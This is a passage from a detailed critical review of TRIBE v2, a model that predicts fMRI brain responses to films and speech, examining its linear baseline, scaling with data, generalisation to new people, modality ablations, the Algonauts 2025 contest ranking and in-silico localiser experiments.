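where $e$ is the list of embeddings, $P$ projects them to 1,152 numbers, $K_d$ is a learned matrix for each delay and $W_s$ is the person's output layer. (The formula leaves out constants.) The set $D$ contains nine delays, one scan apart, and the researchers offset it by five seconds to allow for the blood response. They trained the baseline like TRIBE v2, but for up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly.

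All three steps are linear, so multiplying the matrices gives one fixed weight for each feature, delay and vertex. The baseline therefore has the same form as a voxelwise regression, but it learns from many people at once. Even this linear model did better when trained on several people than on one.

TRIBE v2 beat the baseline on all the training datasets, with a probability below 0.0001 that the difference arose by chance. That is good evidence that the whole network predicts better than this particular linear model. It says less about why, because the transformer differs from the convolution in several ways:

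| | Linear baseline | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stretch of film used | Nine scans | 100 seconds |
| Weight of each moment | Fixed for each delay | Depends on the content |
| Interactions between features | None | Possible |
| Information about position in the window | None | Yes |

The paper doesn't include a linear model with a 100-second kernel, which would show how much of the gain comes from the longer context, or a transformer limited to nine scans, which would test the nonlinearity. The last row also matters because a model with information about position in the window can fit any slow drift left in the scans after detrending.

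The baseline may also be weaker than the best linear model. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it under the same conditions as TRIBE v2, apparently without the penalty on large weights that ridge regression uses. Xu found that the accuracy of linear models on these kinds of data is sensitive to this penalty.

*MIRAGE* (Gocke, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a transformer in a rival model from the Swiss university EPFL. That model takes its embeddings from a single network that processes video, sound and text together. Using the *Friends* data, the researchers fitted linear regressions to the output of successive stages of the model. The correlation was 0.227 for the original embeddings, 0.253 after a step that selects useful layers and 0.305 after the transformer. The transformer produced the largest single gain, though this again combines the effects of longer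 context and nonlinearity.

Xu's results were more mixed. On the Human Connectome Project clips, a simple linear regression scored within about 1% of MIRAGE's 1.1-billion-parameter transformer. The regression had 11 million coefficients and used the film at only one delay. The transformer was clearly better on the other two datasets. The scores were probably so close on the first because everyone in that test watched the same 49 minutes of film. With 11,008 features and only about 3,000 seconds of film, the regression could memorise the typical response to every moment.

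### More hours of training data

Accuracy rises with the amount of training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on increasing numbers of hours from each of the four people in the Courtois NeuroMod data and found a log-linear trend:

$$r(h)=a+b\log_2 h$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours per person, and each doubling of $h$ raises the score by the same amount, $b$. The score was still rising at the largest amount of data available, which the researchers take as a sign that more scans would improve the model.

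More scans would probably help, but the hours needed grow quickly. Going from 8 to 64 hours per person takes three doublings. Three more would take 512 hours per person, about eight times as long as each of these four people spent watching *Friends* and the films. The gains must also level off eventually, because noise in the scans limits the correlation.

The curve covers four people and one kind of material. Each extra hour adds new scenes, which help the shared transformer, and more scans of the same brain, which help that person's output layer. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show whether a thousand hours from a hundred new people would help as much as a thousand hours from these four. The paper calls TRIBE v2 "uniquely positioned" to benefit from growing datasets, but it plots the curve only for TRIBE v2, and a linear model might improve at a similar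 rate.

There is some evidence that adding a different dataset can make predictions less accurate. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained a speech-only model of brain activity on *Friends*, then added 63 hours of scans from people listening to *The Moth*. The average correlation on new stories fell from 0.117 to 0.108. This is surprising, because *The Moth* resembles the test stories more than a sitcom does. Moussa and Toneva suspect that combining datasets requires better handling of the differences between them. TRIBE v2 trains on four datasets at once, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not report how accurate it is when trained on fewer.

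### New people and the group response

For people outside the training data, TRIBE v2 uses its unseen-subject layer and makes the same prediction for everyone who watches the same film. The natural comparison is the group response. For a group of $n$ people whose measured signals at one place are $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is

$$R_{\text{group}}=\operatorname{corr}_t\!\left(\hat y(t),\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i(t)\right)$$

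averaged over places in the brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues compare it with how well one real scan predicts the group. For each person, they correlate that person's signal with the average of everyone else's.

On all four test datasets, TRIBE v2's predictions were closer to the group response than most people's own scans were. On the Human Connectome Project data, it scored about 0.4 on this measure, twice the median person's score. This is a real achievement, because both the people and the material were new to the model. But a single scan is a very noisy guide to the group, so doing better than one is less impressive than it sounds.

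Suppose everyone's signal at some vertex is a shared response with variance 1 plus noise with variance 24. The noise includes scanner noise, stray thoughts and real differences between brains. Two noisy recordings correlate at the share of the variance that is signal, here 1/25, or 0.04. A noise-free curve of the shared response correlates with a noisy recording at the square root of that share, which is 0.2. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of model for repeated scans and explains why noise in one of two signals lowers their correlation less than noise in both.

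The average of very many people's scans is almost noise-free, and one person's scan correlates with it at about 0.2. A model's prediction contains no scanner noise, and a perfect one would correlate with the average at 1. A prediction with a correlation of 0.4 doubles the single scan's correlation but accounts for only $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the variance in the group response.

Another way to read the same score is to ask how many people's scans the prediction is worth. The average of $m$ people correlates with the shared response at

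$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+24}}$$

This reaches 0.4 at $m\approx 4.6$, so in this example the model predicts the group response about as well as scans of four or five people would.

Group size also affects the score. The Human Connectome Project average comes from 176 people, while the 86 people in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database watched ten different films, or about nine people per film. With the same noise as before, the expected correlations are:

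| People in the group | One scan against the others | Perfect prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 49 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 176 | 0.19 | 0.94 |

Even a perfect model would score only 0.52 on the smallest of these groups. The high score on the Human Connectome Project data is therefore partly due to the number of people and, as d'Ascoli and colleagues note, to the stronger scanner. A lower score on another dataset would not necessarily mean that the predictions were worse.

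Moussa and Toneva likewise caution that the agreement between one listener and the rest is not a strict upper limit on their own model's group score, because the model's prediction doesn't contain the noise of an individual scan. In the primary auditory cortex, that agreement is 0.27, while the model's prediction correlates with the group response at about 0.55.

### Predicting one person's scan

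A model can predict a group's response well and still predict any one person's response poorly. In the example above, a prediction that correlates with the shared response at 0.4 would correlate with one person's scan at only $0.4\times0.2=0.08$, provided its errors are unrelated to that person's noise. Some of the remaining variation is specific to the person and could in principle be predicted, but not by a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

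Gocke and colleagues tested the released weights on individual scans from the Algonauts competition. They projected TRIBE v2's predicted typical response into the competition's 1,000 parcels. The scans come from the same four people as the Courtois NeuroMod training data, so these are known people, but the release has no output layers for them.

| Model | *Friends*, season 7 | Unfamiliar films |
| --- | --- | --- |
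| Linear regression for each person | 0.204 | 0.104 |
| TRIBE v2, released weights | 0.187 | 0.116 |
| TRIBE v1, 1,000 networks | 0.320 | 0.215 |
| MIRAGE, one network | 0.310 | 0.217 |

TRIBE v2 scored slightly lower than a linear regression fitted to each person on a new season of *Friends*, and slightly higher on unfamiliar films. It did much worse than its predecessor on both. The comparison disadvantages TRIBE v2 because every other model in the table had an output layer fitted to the person it predicted. Gocke and colleagues call the scores a lower bound for that reason. The competition's scans also still contain slow drift, which the other models could learn. TRIBE v2 could not learn it because it was trained on detrended scans.

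Still, these are the weights that users can download. Anyone using them to predict an individual's scan can expect results closer to the second row of the table than to the scores in Meta's paper for the 25 training participants.

The third row is also easy to misread. The winning competition entry was version 1, but the TRIBE v2 paper reprints the ranking with a caption that gives first place to TRIBE v2. The winning entry also averaged 1,000 networks, whereas the released TRIBE v2 is a single network. Gocke and colleagues found that averaging raised the score on the unfamiliar films by about 10%, from 0.196 for a single version 1 network. *MultiFlow* (2026) trained one network of the version 1 design and got 0.267 on season 7, compared with 0.320 for the winning ensemble. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging, because the network received embeddings from ten extractors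 and the design was built for three.

### Fine-tuning on a new person

TRIBE v2 can learn how a new person differs from the average if it is fine-tuned on some of that person's scans. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on half of each test participant's data, at most an hour, and tested it on the other half. Based on the sizes of the datasets, that half averages about 14 minutes for Narratives, 30 for the Human Connectome Project, 48 for Le Petit Prince and 56 for the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database.

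To get the shared and personal parts of the new output layer, they took the matrix $L$ of the unseen-subject layer and approximated it with a singular value decomposition of rank 128:

$$L\approx U S V^{\top}$$

This is the closest approximation that 128 patterns can give, measured by squared error. All participants share $SV^{\top}$ and each gets their own copy of $U$, so their predictions start from nearly the same typical response and move away from it during fine-tuning. The researchers then trained every parameter of the model, including the transformer, for one pass through the new data.

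Fine-tuning raised the encoding scores on all four datasets. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on the same person. The phrase "several-fold improvements in accuracy" in the paper's abstract probably refers to this comparison.

However, the ratio mostly measures the benefit of pretraining. One model had already learned from 451.6 hours of scans, and the other started from nothing with an hour or less. Moussa and Toneva measured how badly linear models do with so little data. They took 19 people who had listened to a 56-minute story, trained a separate regression on the first part of each person's scan and tested it on the last ten minutes. The table gives the change in score relative to their model's prediction without any data from that person:

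| Scans from the new person | Linear regression | RABBiT, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | −30% | +21% |
| 10 minutes | −9% | +31% |
| 20 minutes | +6% | +48% |
| 40 minutes | +26% | +56% |

With five minutes of data, the regression was worse than a prediction of the average listener, and it took 40 minutes to become reliably better. Such a model is therefore easier to beat by a large ratio when scans are short. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report a comparison with a linear model that was also pretrained on many people and then fine-tuned. They had a pretrained linear model, but they report its results only without fine-tuning.

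It is also unclear how closely the fine-tuned models were fitted to individuals. The results section describes fine-tuning "on each subject", but the methods section describes one set of output layers for all the participants in a study. If the researchers trained on everyone together, the shared transformer learned from 73 to 90 hours of new scans per study, not just one person's hour, and could have adapted to the study's scanner and stories as well as to the individuals. For Narratives, a person's 14 minutes of data make only about eight 100-second windows, which is very little for adjusting 2.6 million weights specific to that person in one pass.

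A simple test would be to predict each person's scan with someone else's fine-tuned layer. If the score barely fell, most of the gain would have come from adapting to the study. The paper doesn't specify whether the test half contained the same material for everyone. If it differed between people, the model could have trained on one listener's response to a passage and then been tested on another listener's response to the same passage.

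### RABBiT and TRIBE v2 on spoken stories

Moussa and Toneva, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, ran the most direct independent test of TRIBE v2 on new people. Their own model, RABBiT, predicts brain activity from sound alone and was trained on six people watching *Friends*. It uses a speech network with 90 million weights and has 12.9 million trainable parameters, while TRIBE v2 has more than four billion frozen weights and 177 million trainable parameters.

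Moussa and Toneva tested both models on seven stories from Narratives and the English recording of *The Little Prince*, with 324 listeners in total. Neither model had been trained on these people or stories. The researchers ran the released TRIBE v2 with Meta's code and a blank video input, then correlated both models' predictions with the group response in brain areas that process sound and language.

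RABBiT was more accurate overall, with its largest lead in the auditory cortex and the language areas of the temporal lobe. The two models were about equal in the frontal language areas. TRIBE v2 was better in one region, the precuneus and the neighbouring posterior cingulate cortex.

Moussa and Toneva report the size of RABBiT's lead for two recordings. Its average correlation in the language areas was 0.10 higher on one Narratives story and 0.12 higher on one section of *The Little Prince*. To check that a timing error hadn't produced the lead, they shifted the alignment by one scan in each direction, and the lead ranged from 0.10 to 0.14. That is a large difference, given that correlations with the group response in the frontal language areas are often below 0.2.

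The blank video input does not make the test unfair. The listeners had nothing to watch, and TRIBE v2 had been trained to work without video, both through modality dropout and on data from eight people who heard stories without pictures. Moussa and Toneva also checked that the model's whole-brain scores on several stories fell within the range in Meta's paper, so they probably ran it correctly.

Two other differences may have favoured RABBiT. First, TRIBE v2 was given the stories in chunks of about 62 seconds, and its predictions were joined afterwards, although it was trained on 100-second windows. With shorter chunks, the transformer more often lacks the preceding speech. If the transcript was cut in the same places, Llama also lost most of the seven minutes of context it can use. Second, RABBiT's training directly rewards a high correlation, the measure used in the test, and concentrates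 on 30 regions chosen largely for speech and language, whereas TRIBE v2 minimises squared error over the whole cortex and has to handle video as well.

For someone who only wants to know how listeners' brains respond to a story, RABBiT, a much smaller specialist model, seems to be the better choice. The result doesn't make it the better general model, and it can't predict the response to a silent film at all. Moussa and Toneva didn't compare the models after fine-tuning, because they tested TRIBE v2 only without data from the new listeners.

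Meta keeps TRIBE v2's pretrained networks frozen, whereas RABBiT adjusts its speech network slightly during training on brain scans. When Moussa and Toneva froze that network, accuracy on new people fell to about 60% of its previous level, the largest drop from removing any part of the model. Replacing the network with a larger one made almost no difference. d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that frozen networks cope better with unfamiliar material, but this experiment suggests the opposite, at least for speech.

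## What does combining video, audio and text add?

To find out what each modality contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE v2 on subsets of video, audio and text. They scored each version on the four Algonauts participants, who watched *Friends* and four films. Among the single-modality versions, video had the highest average score across the cortex, followed by audio and then text. The model with all three modalities scored higher than any single-modality version.

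The paper shows these results only as a plot, but d'Ascoli and colleagues had already published numbers from the same experiment on version 1. Its encoding score was 0.22 with text alone, 0.24 with audio alone and 0.25 with video alone. The best pair, text and video, scored 0.30, and all three together scored 0.31. Version 2's scores are probably lower, because its scans no longer contain the slow drift.

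Adding a second modality helps a lot, but adding a third helps very little. Squaring the scores gives the approximate share of variance predicted, which is about 5.8% for audio alone. Adding audio to text and video raises the share from 9.0% to 9.6%, although rounding in the published scores makes that increase uncertain. A film's words and pictures predict almost everything about the brain that its sound predicts. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) uses the same kind of subtraction on recordings of the brain's electrical activity to isolate what only vision or only language features predict.

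Which modality ranks last depends on the networks that supply the embeddings. Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs*, tested one network per modality on the same four people. *MultiFlow* includes a similar test with several networks per modality.

| | Text | Audio | Video | Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRIBE v1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
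| Torrico Villanueva and colleagues | 0.230 | 0.173 | 0.229 | 0.304 |
| *MultiFlow* | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.204 | 0.321 |

(In the lower two rows, "everything" includes networks that process several modalities at once.)

In both tests, text does at least as well as video, and audio does much worse than either. A likely reason is the length of audio each network receives. TRIBE's audio network processes up to 60 seconds at a time, enough to pick up words and topics, while Torrico Villanueva and colleagues gave theirs only the 1.49 seconds for each scan.

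Text is also more useful with more context. Version 1's text-only model kept scoring higher as the researchers lengthened its context to 1,024 words. Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *VIBE*, got a clear gain from giving their language model the whole transcript of a clip instead of a short window. But Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain*, found that text added nothing to sound and pictures, so they dropped it. They suggest that text may be redundant when people watch films in a familiar language. However, they used BERT, an older language model, with at most 512 tokens of context, and that seems at least as likely to explain the result.

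### Which input predicts which area

In TRIBE v2, audio is the best single predictor near the auditory cortex, video in the occipital and parietal lobes, and text in the language areas and large parts of the prefrontal lobe. Schad and colleagues found much the same layout using other networks and a different method, in which they disturbed sets of features in many combinations and averaged each set's effect on the score. This agreement makes the broad layout credible, though neuroscientists would have expected that layout beforehand.

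The full model's advantage over the best single-modality version reaches 50% around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and is smaller in the prefrontal lobe. For version 1, d'Ascoli and colleagues reported gains of up to 30% in similar areas of one participant's brain. Both percentages are the highest anywhere in the cortex, and they are relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 would count as 50%.

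In the primary visual cortex, version 1 with all three modalities predicted responses less accurately than the video-only version. This may be because a single network had to predict the whole cortex from all three inputs. Similarly, when Schad and colleagues trained separate models for different groups of areas, the visual cortex gained the most from having its own. The v2 paper doesn't mention whether version 2 has the same weakness.

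### Does a better prediction mean that an area integrates the senses?

d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude from the gains that their model "effectively captures interactions between modalities", and they use its maps to study how the cortex integrates the senses. The gains alone don't support this.

Suppose the signal at a vertex is the sum of a response to voices, a response to faces and noise:

$$y(t)=a(t)+b(t)+\varepsilon(t)$$

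The two responses have a variance of 1 each and the noise has a variance of 8. Voices and faces come and go independently, and the vertex responds to a voice in the same way whether or not a face is on screen. A perfect model of either response alone correlates with the signal at $\sqrt{1/10}=0.32$. A perfect model of both reaches $\sqrt{2/10}=0.45$, a gain of 41%, even though neither response affects the other. With three independent responses of equal size, the gain is $\sqrt{3}-1$, or 73%. Adding independent responses could therefore produce the 50% gain at the junction.

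Such sums are likely in fMRI because each vertex averages over millions of neurons. If some of these neurons respond only to voices and others only to faces, the vertex's signal includes both responses, even if no single neuron receives both inputs.

Information theory gives a more general form of the problem. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), a study of AI models that process images and text, splits the information that vision $V$ and language $L$ provide about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

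$$I(V,L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

Here $R$ is information that both provide, $U_V$ and $U_L$ are what only one of them provides, and $S$ is available only from the two together. Removing vision from a model that has both takes away $U_V+S$. An ablation measures that sum, so a large drop may come entirely from $U_V$, the information that only the picture contains.

The shared part $R$ causes the opposite mistake. In a film, an explosion is both a flash and a bang, so a soundtrack can predict activity in an area that responds only to light. The embeddings overlap a lot. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues included Qwen2.5-Omni, a network that processes video, sound and text together. It scored 0.276 alone, higher than any other network they tried, but removing it from the full set lowered the score only from 0.304 to 0.301.

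This is a problem for the map that d'Ascoli and colleagues use to locate integration. They colour each place red, green and blue according to how well the text-only, audio-only and video-only versions predict it, and write that the mixing of colours "quantifies multisensory integration". The superior temporal lobe is yellow, for text and audio, and so are parts of the fluid-filled ventricles. But the text is a transcript of the words people heard, not a separate sense, so an area that processes speech should be yellow even if it receives only sound.

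Parts of the visual cortex and the hippocampus are colored cyan, for audio and video, a combination that does involve two senses. Sights and sounds that occur together, such as a flash and a bang, could explain some of this. However, Moussa and Toneva report that their speech-only model also beat TRIBE v2 in visual areas when people listened to stories with nothing to watch. This suggests that some activity in those areas follows the sound itself, perhaps because listeners imagine the scene or change how closely they attend. The result doesn't show that those areas combine sound with pictures.

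*Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) uses a stricter test. It removes one modality's features from a multimodal network's embeddings before predicting the scans, which also removes the information shared with that modality. Removing video features reduced accuracy more than removing speech features did.

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) goes further, with recordings from electrodes inside the brains of seven epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19 who watched films. The researchers compared many networks at 1,090 recording sites. In the weakest test, a network or combination of networks with both vision and language had to beat every single-modality network. At the onsets of words, 213 sites passed, and at scene cuts 60 did. Only 12 sites passed at both. According to the text, all 12 also passed a final test, in which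 a network that mixes vision and language nonlinearly had to beat features merely placed side by side. (The paper's table gives 28, which can't be right if only those 12 were eligible.)

Twelve sites may be an undercount, since an area that integrates sight and speech only when someone is talking could fail the test at scene cuts. But the drop from 213 to 12 shows how much the count depends on the test, and TRIBE v2's ablation resembles the weakest test. The largest cluster of sites that passed the weaker tests was around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, close to where TRIBE v2 gains most from combining video, audio and text, so it is plausible that the brain integrates them there.

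d'Ascoli and colleagues could run a similar control cheaply, because they already have the three single-modality versions. They could add up the three predictions with the best weights for each vertex and compare the sum with the full model. Only where the full model wins would there be evidence of something beyond addition. Even there, a better-trained network could be the reason. In *MultiFlow*, several visual networks together scored 0.204 and the best one alone 0.193, a gain that involves no second sense.

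### Five components in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues also looked for familiar brain networks in the unseen-subject layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a brain map. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which approximates the layer's matrix $L$ by a product of two smaller ones:

$$L\approx A\,S$$

The matrix $S$ contains five brain maps that are as statistically independent as possible, and $A$ contains the weights for mixing them. The maps resemble the primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion areas, the default mode network and the visual system. The researchers checked this with Neurosynth, a tool that combines published brain-imaging results by keyword. Each map correlated strongly with the Neurosynth map for one of five keywords.

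The researchers chose the number five. They call the maps "the top five components", but the software computed only five, and their order has no meaning, according to the methods section. With ten components, the visual system might split into several parts, and with three, hearing and language might merge. The researchers also chose five keywords, which helps explain why the match looks so neat. Schad and colleagues use an atlas of seven networks, based on which areas' activity rises and falls together when people rest, so there's no agreed number that the analysis had to recover.

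The resemblance is also less surprising than it looks, because areas in the same network tend to be active together, and a layer trained on scans has to learn this to predict them well. ICA finds similar networks when applied directly to scans of people at rest. Applying ICA to the linear baseline's output layer would help show where the five maps come from. If the same maps appeared there, they would come from the scans and not from anything special about the transformer.

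### The Algonauts 2025 contest

Gifford and colleagues organised the contest to encourage multimodal models that also work on material unlike their training data. The final ranking depended on six such films and programmes, including *Pulp Fiction*, the animated *Princess Mononoke* and a silent Charlie Chaplin film. TRIBE v1 came first out of 263 teams, although a table caption in the v2 paper lists version 2 as the winner.

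The next three teams also started from frozen pretrained networks, but combined the embeddings in different ways. TRIBE v1 joins the three modalities and uses one transformer both to combine them and to relate different moments. VIBE, by Schad and colleagues, uses a small transformer to mix features from the same moment, then a second one to exchange information between moments.

In *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025) used a separate recurrent network for each modality. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries memory from one step to the next. The model averages the networks' outputs and passes the result to another recurrent network. Replacing the plain average with learned weights or attention did not improve the score.

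Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, the MedARC team, built the simplest of the four models. They took embeddings from five pretrained networks, two of them multimodal language models, smoothed each over time with a convolution, and added them up. Everything after the pretrained networks is linear. The model has 3.5 million trainable parameters and trains in under two minutes.

All four teams averaged the predictions of many trained networks, a technique called ensembling. The last column of the table comes from *MultiFlow*, which retrained three of the designs as single networks on its own ten sets of embeddings.

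| Place | Entry | Networks averaged | Contest score | Single network, *MultiFlow* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TRIBE v1 | 1,000 | 0.2146 | 0.171 |
| 2 | VIBE | 20 per group of areas | 0.2096 | 0.197 |
| 3 | Recurrent networks | 100 | 0.2094 | Not tested |
| 4 | MedARC | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel | 0.2085 | 0.205 |

Ensembling added 0.011 to MedARC's score and about 0.019 to TRIBE v1's, both more than the 0.006 between first place and fourth. With one network each, MedARC's linear design was ahead. Its standard model scored 0.203, while Gocke and colleagues reported 0.196 for TRIBE v1. The lead was larger in *MultiFlow*'s test, but that test used embeddings that don't suit TRIBE's design.

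The ranking was fragile in other ways too. In the contest's first phase, on a new season of *Friends*, VIBE beat TRIBE v1 by 0.3198 to 0.3195. After the deadline, Schad and colleagues fixed bugs and reached 0.2125 on the final films, and MedARC reached 0.2117 by averaging 20 networks for each parcel instead of five. The recurrent networks did better than TRIBE v1 on one of the four participants.

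Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, conclude that architecture hardly mattered and that ensembling decided the winner. Both belong to the MedARC team, which had the simplest architecture, but the numbers mostly support them. They are less convincing on why TRIBE v1 won. They credit its weighting scheme, which gives each network $m$ a weight in each parcel according to its validation score $r_m$:

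$$w_m=\frac{\exp(r_m/0.3)}{\sum_n \exp(r_n/0.3)}$$

Under this formula, a network that scores 0.32 gets only 7% more weight than one that scores 0.30, so the scheme is close to a plain average. Schad and colleagues found that a plain average works as well as anything more elaborate. TRIBE v1's lead more likely comes from the number and variety of its networks than from their weighting.

Scotti and Tripathy also suggest that modality dropout, which randomly blanks inputs during training, helped TRIBE v1 with the silent Chaplin film. But TRIBE v1 averaged 0.169 on that film, while MedARC's linear model scored 0.175 with meaningless placeholder text and 0.180 in a version without text features.

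Architecture does have some effect. *Improving Multimodal Brain Encoding Model with Dynamic Subject-awareness Routing* (2025) keeps TRIBE's way of combining modalities and changes only the output stage. One new output stage lowered the score from 0.256 to 0.247 and another raised it to 0.267. Both changes are larger than the gap between first and fourth place in the contest. Features don't explain the ranking, since the third-placed team relied partly on older networks such as BERT.

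The top four designs all have access to a long stretch of film. On a held-out season of *Friends*, MedARC's linear model scored 0.200 without the convolution over time, 0.282 with one that covered nine scans, and 0.304 with one that covered 45 scans, or 67 seconds. TRIBE v2's linear baseline covers only nine scans, so some of the transformer's lead over it probably comes from the longer window, which a linear model can also use.

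## Does it reproduce classic brain-scanning experiments?

Most fMRI experiments present simple, controlled stimuli, such as photographs of faces and houses, rather than films or stories, and compare the responses. Researchers can run such an experiment "in silico" by giving the same stimuli to a model and analysing its predictions as if they were scans. Meta promises that TRIBE v2 lets researchers test hypotheses "without the need for human subjects in every experiment". For that, the model should at least reproduce results that neuroscientists already know.

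d'Ascoli and colleagues tried this with tasks from Individual Brain Charting, a project that takes the same volunteers through a long battery of classic experiments. Many of the tasks are localisers, short experiments that find the part of the brain that responds to faces, for example, or to language. The researchers used the unseen-subject layer to predict a typical response and compared the resulting maps with the project's real ones, averaged over its participants.

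### How the experiments run

The visual experiments use pictures from two of the project's tasks. The researchers turn each picture into a one-second still video and present the videos in random order, one every eight seconds. The predicted signal rises in the visual areas on the underside of the brain and peaks five seconds after a picture appears.

That peak comes at the right time, but partly because of the fixed five-second shift. With that shift, even a model that responded only to the current picture would peak at five seconds. The timing is worse for pure tones, where Strawa found that the predicted responses peak two to three seconds later than the built-in delay assumes.

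To get a contrast map for faces, the researchers take the predictions at the five-second peak and subtract the average prediction for the other categories. With $k$ categories, the contrast for category $c$ at vertex $v$ is

$$C_c(v)=\hat y_c(v)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\hat y_j(v)$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.30 for faces at a vertex, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for places, bodies and written characters. The face contrast is 0.30 minus the average of the other three, or 0.20. The subtraction removes what the responses to all the pictures share, such as the reaction to any sudden image.

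Contrasting predictions can also cancel some of the model's errors. Still pictures are unfamiliar input for TRIBE v2, because its training videos contained natural movement. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, including d'Ascoli, 2026) calls this use of the model "significantly out-of-distribution". If the lack of movement shifts the predictions for all pictures equally, the contrast between them stays the same.

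Under the formula, the contrasts for all $k$ categories add up to zero at every vertex, so if all but one of the maps are right, the last one must be right too. Several matching maps from one task are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent matches.

It isn't certain that the researchers used this formula for the published maps. The methods section describes the subtraction, but the caption of the figure with the visual results describes fitting a general linear model to the whole predicted time series. That is also the method they give for the language experiments:

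$$\hat y_v(t)=\sum_c \beta_{c,v}\,(s_c*h)(t)+\varepsilon_v(t)$$

Here $s_c(t)$ is 1 while a stimulus of type $c$ is playing and 0 otherwise. Convolving it with $h$, a standard curve of the blood response, delays and smooths it. The fit finds the weights $\beta_{c,v}$, and the contrast is the difference between two weights divided by its uncertainty, which gives a z-score. (The methods section describes a convolution of $h$ with the predicted responses instead of the stimulus timings. That would apply the blood response twice and is probably a slip.)

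TRIBE v2 always gives the same output for the same input, so its z-scores, unlike those from a real study, can't reflect scanner noise or differences between people. For this reason, d'Ascoli and colleagues compare the pattern of the maps rather than the size of the values, by correlating predicted and measured z-scores across 360 parcels.

### Faces, places, bodies and written characters

The predicted maps look like the measured ones, and d'Ascoli and colleagues report a significant correlation between them. Pictures of faces activate the fusiform face area, and pictures of places activate the parahippocampal place area. Bodies activate the extrastriate body area, and written characters activate the visual word-form area.

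The sizes of the correlations appear only in the plots. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, puts them at 0.64 for faces and 0.79 for places. If these second-hand figures are right, the predicted maps account for 41% of the variation between parcels for faces and 62% for places.

Those would be good results for a model trained on films and stories, without labels for which pictures show faces. It had to learn the link between faces and the fusiform area from scenes that contained many other things, then apply it to isolated photographs.

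It is unclear how specific the match is. A demanding test would check that the predicted face map resembles the measured face map more than it resembles the measured body map. Without such comparisons, we can't rule out that the model can only tell people from scenes, which might be enough to do fairly well on both maps. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers tested the correlations for significance. Neighbouring parcels tend to have similar values, so 360 parcels provide far fewer than 360 independent data points, and a test that ignored this would make chance matches look significant.

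The methods section also names nine areas of interest across the visual and language experiments but gives only eight labels from the brain atlas. If the labels are matched to the areas in order, the visual word-form area is assigned A5, an auditory parcel, so one label is probably missing at that point. The label for the place area, PH, is also doubtful, because *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses three other parcels of the same atlas for that area, PHA1 to PHA3. These problems don't affect the correlations, which cover all 360 parcels, but they make it harder to check the claim that the model found each particular area.

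The Decoder reported that TRIBE v2 pinpointed the known regions "every time", which is accurate for the four categories in the paper. But the project's battery contains many other tasks, and d'Ascoli and colleagues replicated only some of them and didn't explain how they chose.

The TRIBE v2 paper attributes the model's success to its varied training material. This is plausible, but testing it would require a version trained on less varied material, such as *Friends* alone. These experiments also lack the linear baseline. V-JEPA 2's embeddings probably already separate faces from places, so a linear readout might find the same brain areas, which would suggest that the transformer contributed little to the result.

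### Speech, pain and sentence structure

The language experiments depart further from the originals.

| Comparison | Participants in the scanner | Input to TRIBE v2 | Areas where the prediction matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech and no speech | Watched a film | Clips from the Algonauts data | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area |
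| Speech and natural sounds | Heard recordings | Recordings, eight seconds apart | The same |
| Emotional and physical pain | Read French sentences | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | Temporo-parietal junction, middle temporal gyrus |
| Sentences and word lists | Read French words | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | Temporo-parietal junction, mainly on the left |
| Complex and simple sentences | Read French words | Synthetic English speech and its transcript | Broca's area, mainly on the left |

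OwnYourAI reports a correlation of 0.79 for speech against no speech and 0.50 for emotional against physical pain. The lower score for pain makes sense because speech and silence differ in sound as well as meaning, while two sentences about pain may differ only in meaning. The measured map for a subtle comparison is also noisier, which lowers the score that even a perfect model could reach. If the average of the real maps had a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation would be $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, and a score of 0.50 would be fairly close to it. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't estimate a ceiling for these maps, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model.

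The first comparison in the table is the weakest test of generalisation. The researchers couldn't download the film that the volunteers had watched, so they used clips with and without speech from the Algonauts data. They had trained TRIBE v2 on most of that data, and the methods section doesn't specify whether the clips came from the held-out part. The model could not have memorised the map it had to match, because that map comes from different people watching a different film. But the experiment doesn't show that the model can handle new stimuli, since it may already have learned the brain responses to these clips.

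The source of the real map in the second comparison is unclear because the methods section names the project's Audio task, but the figure names the ArchiSocial task.

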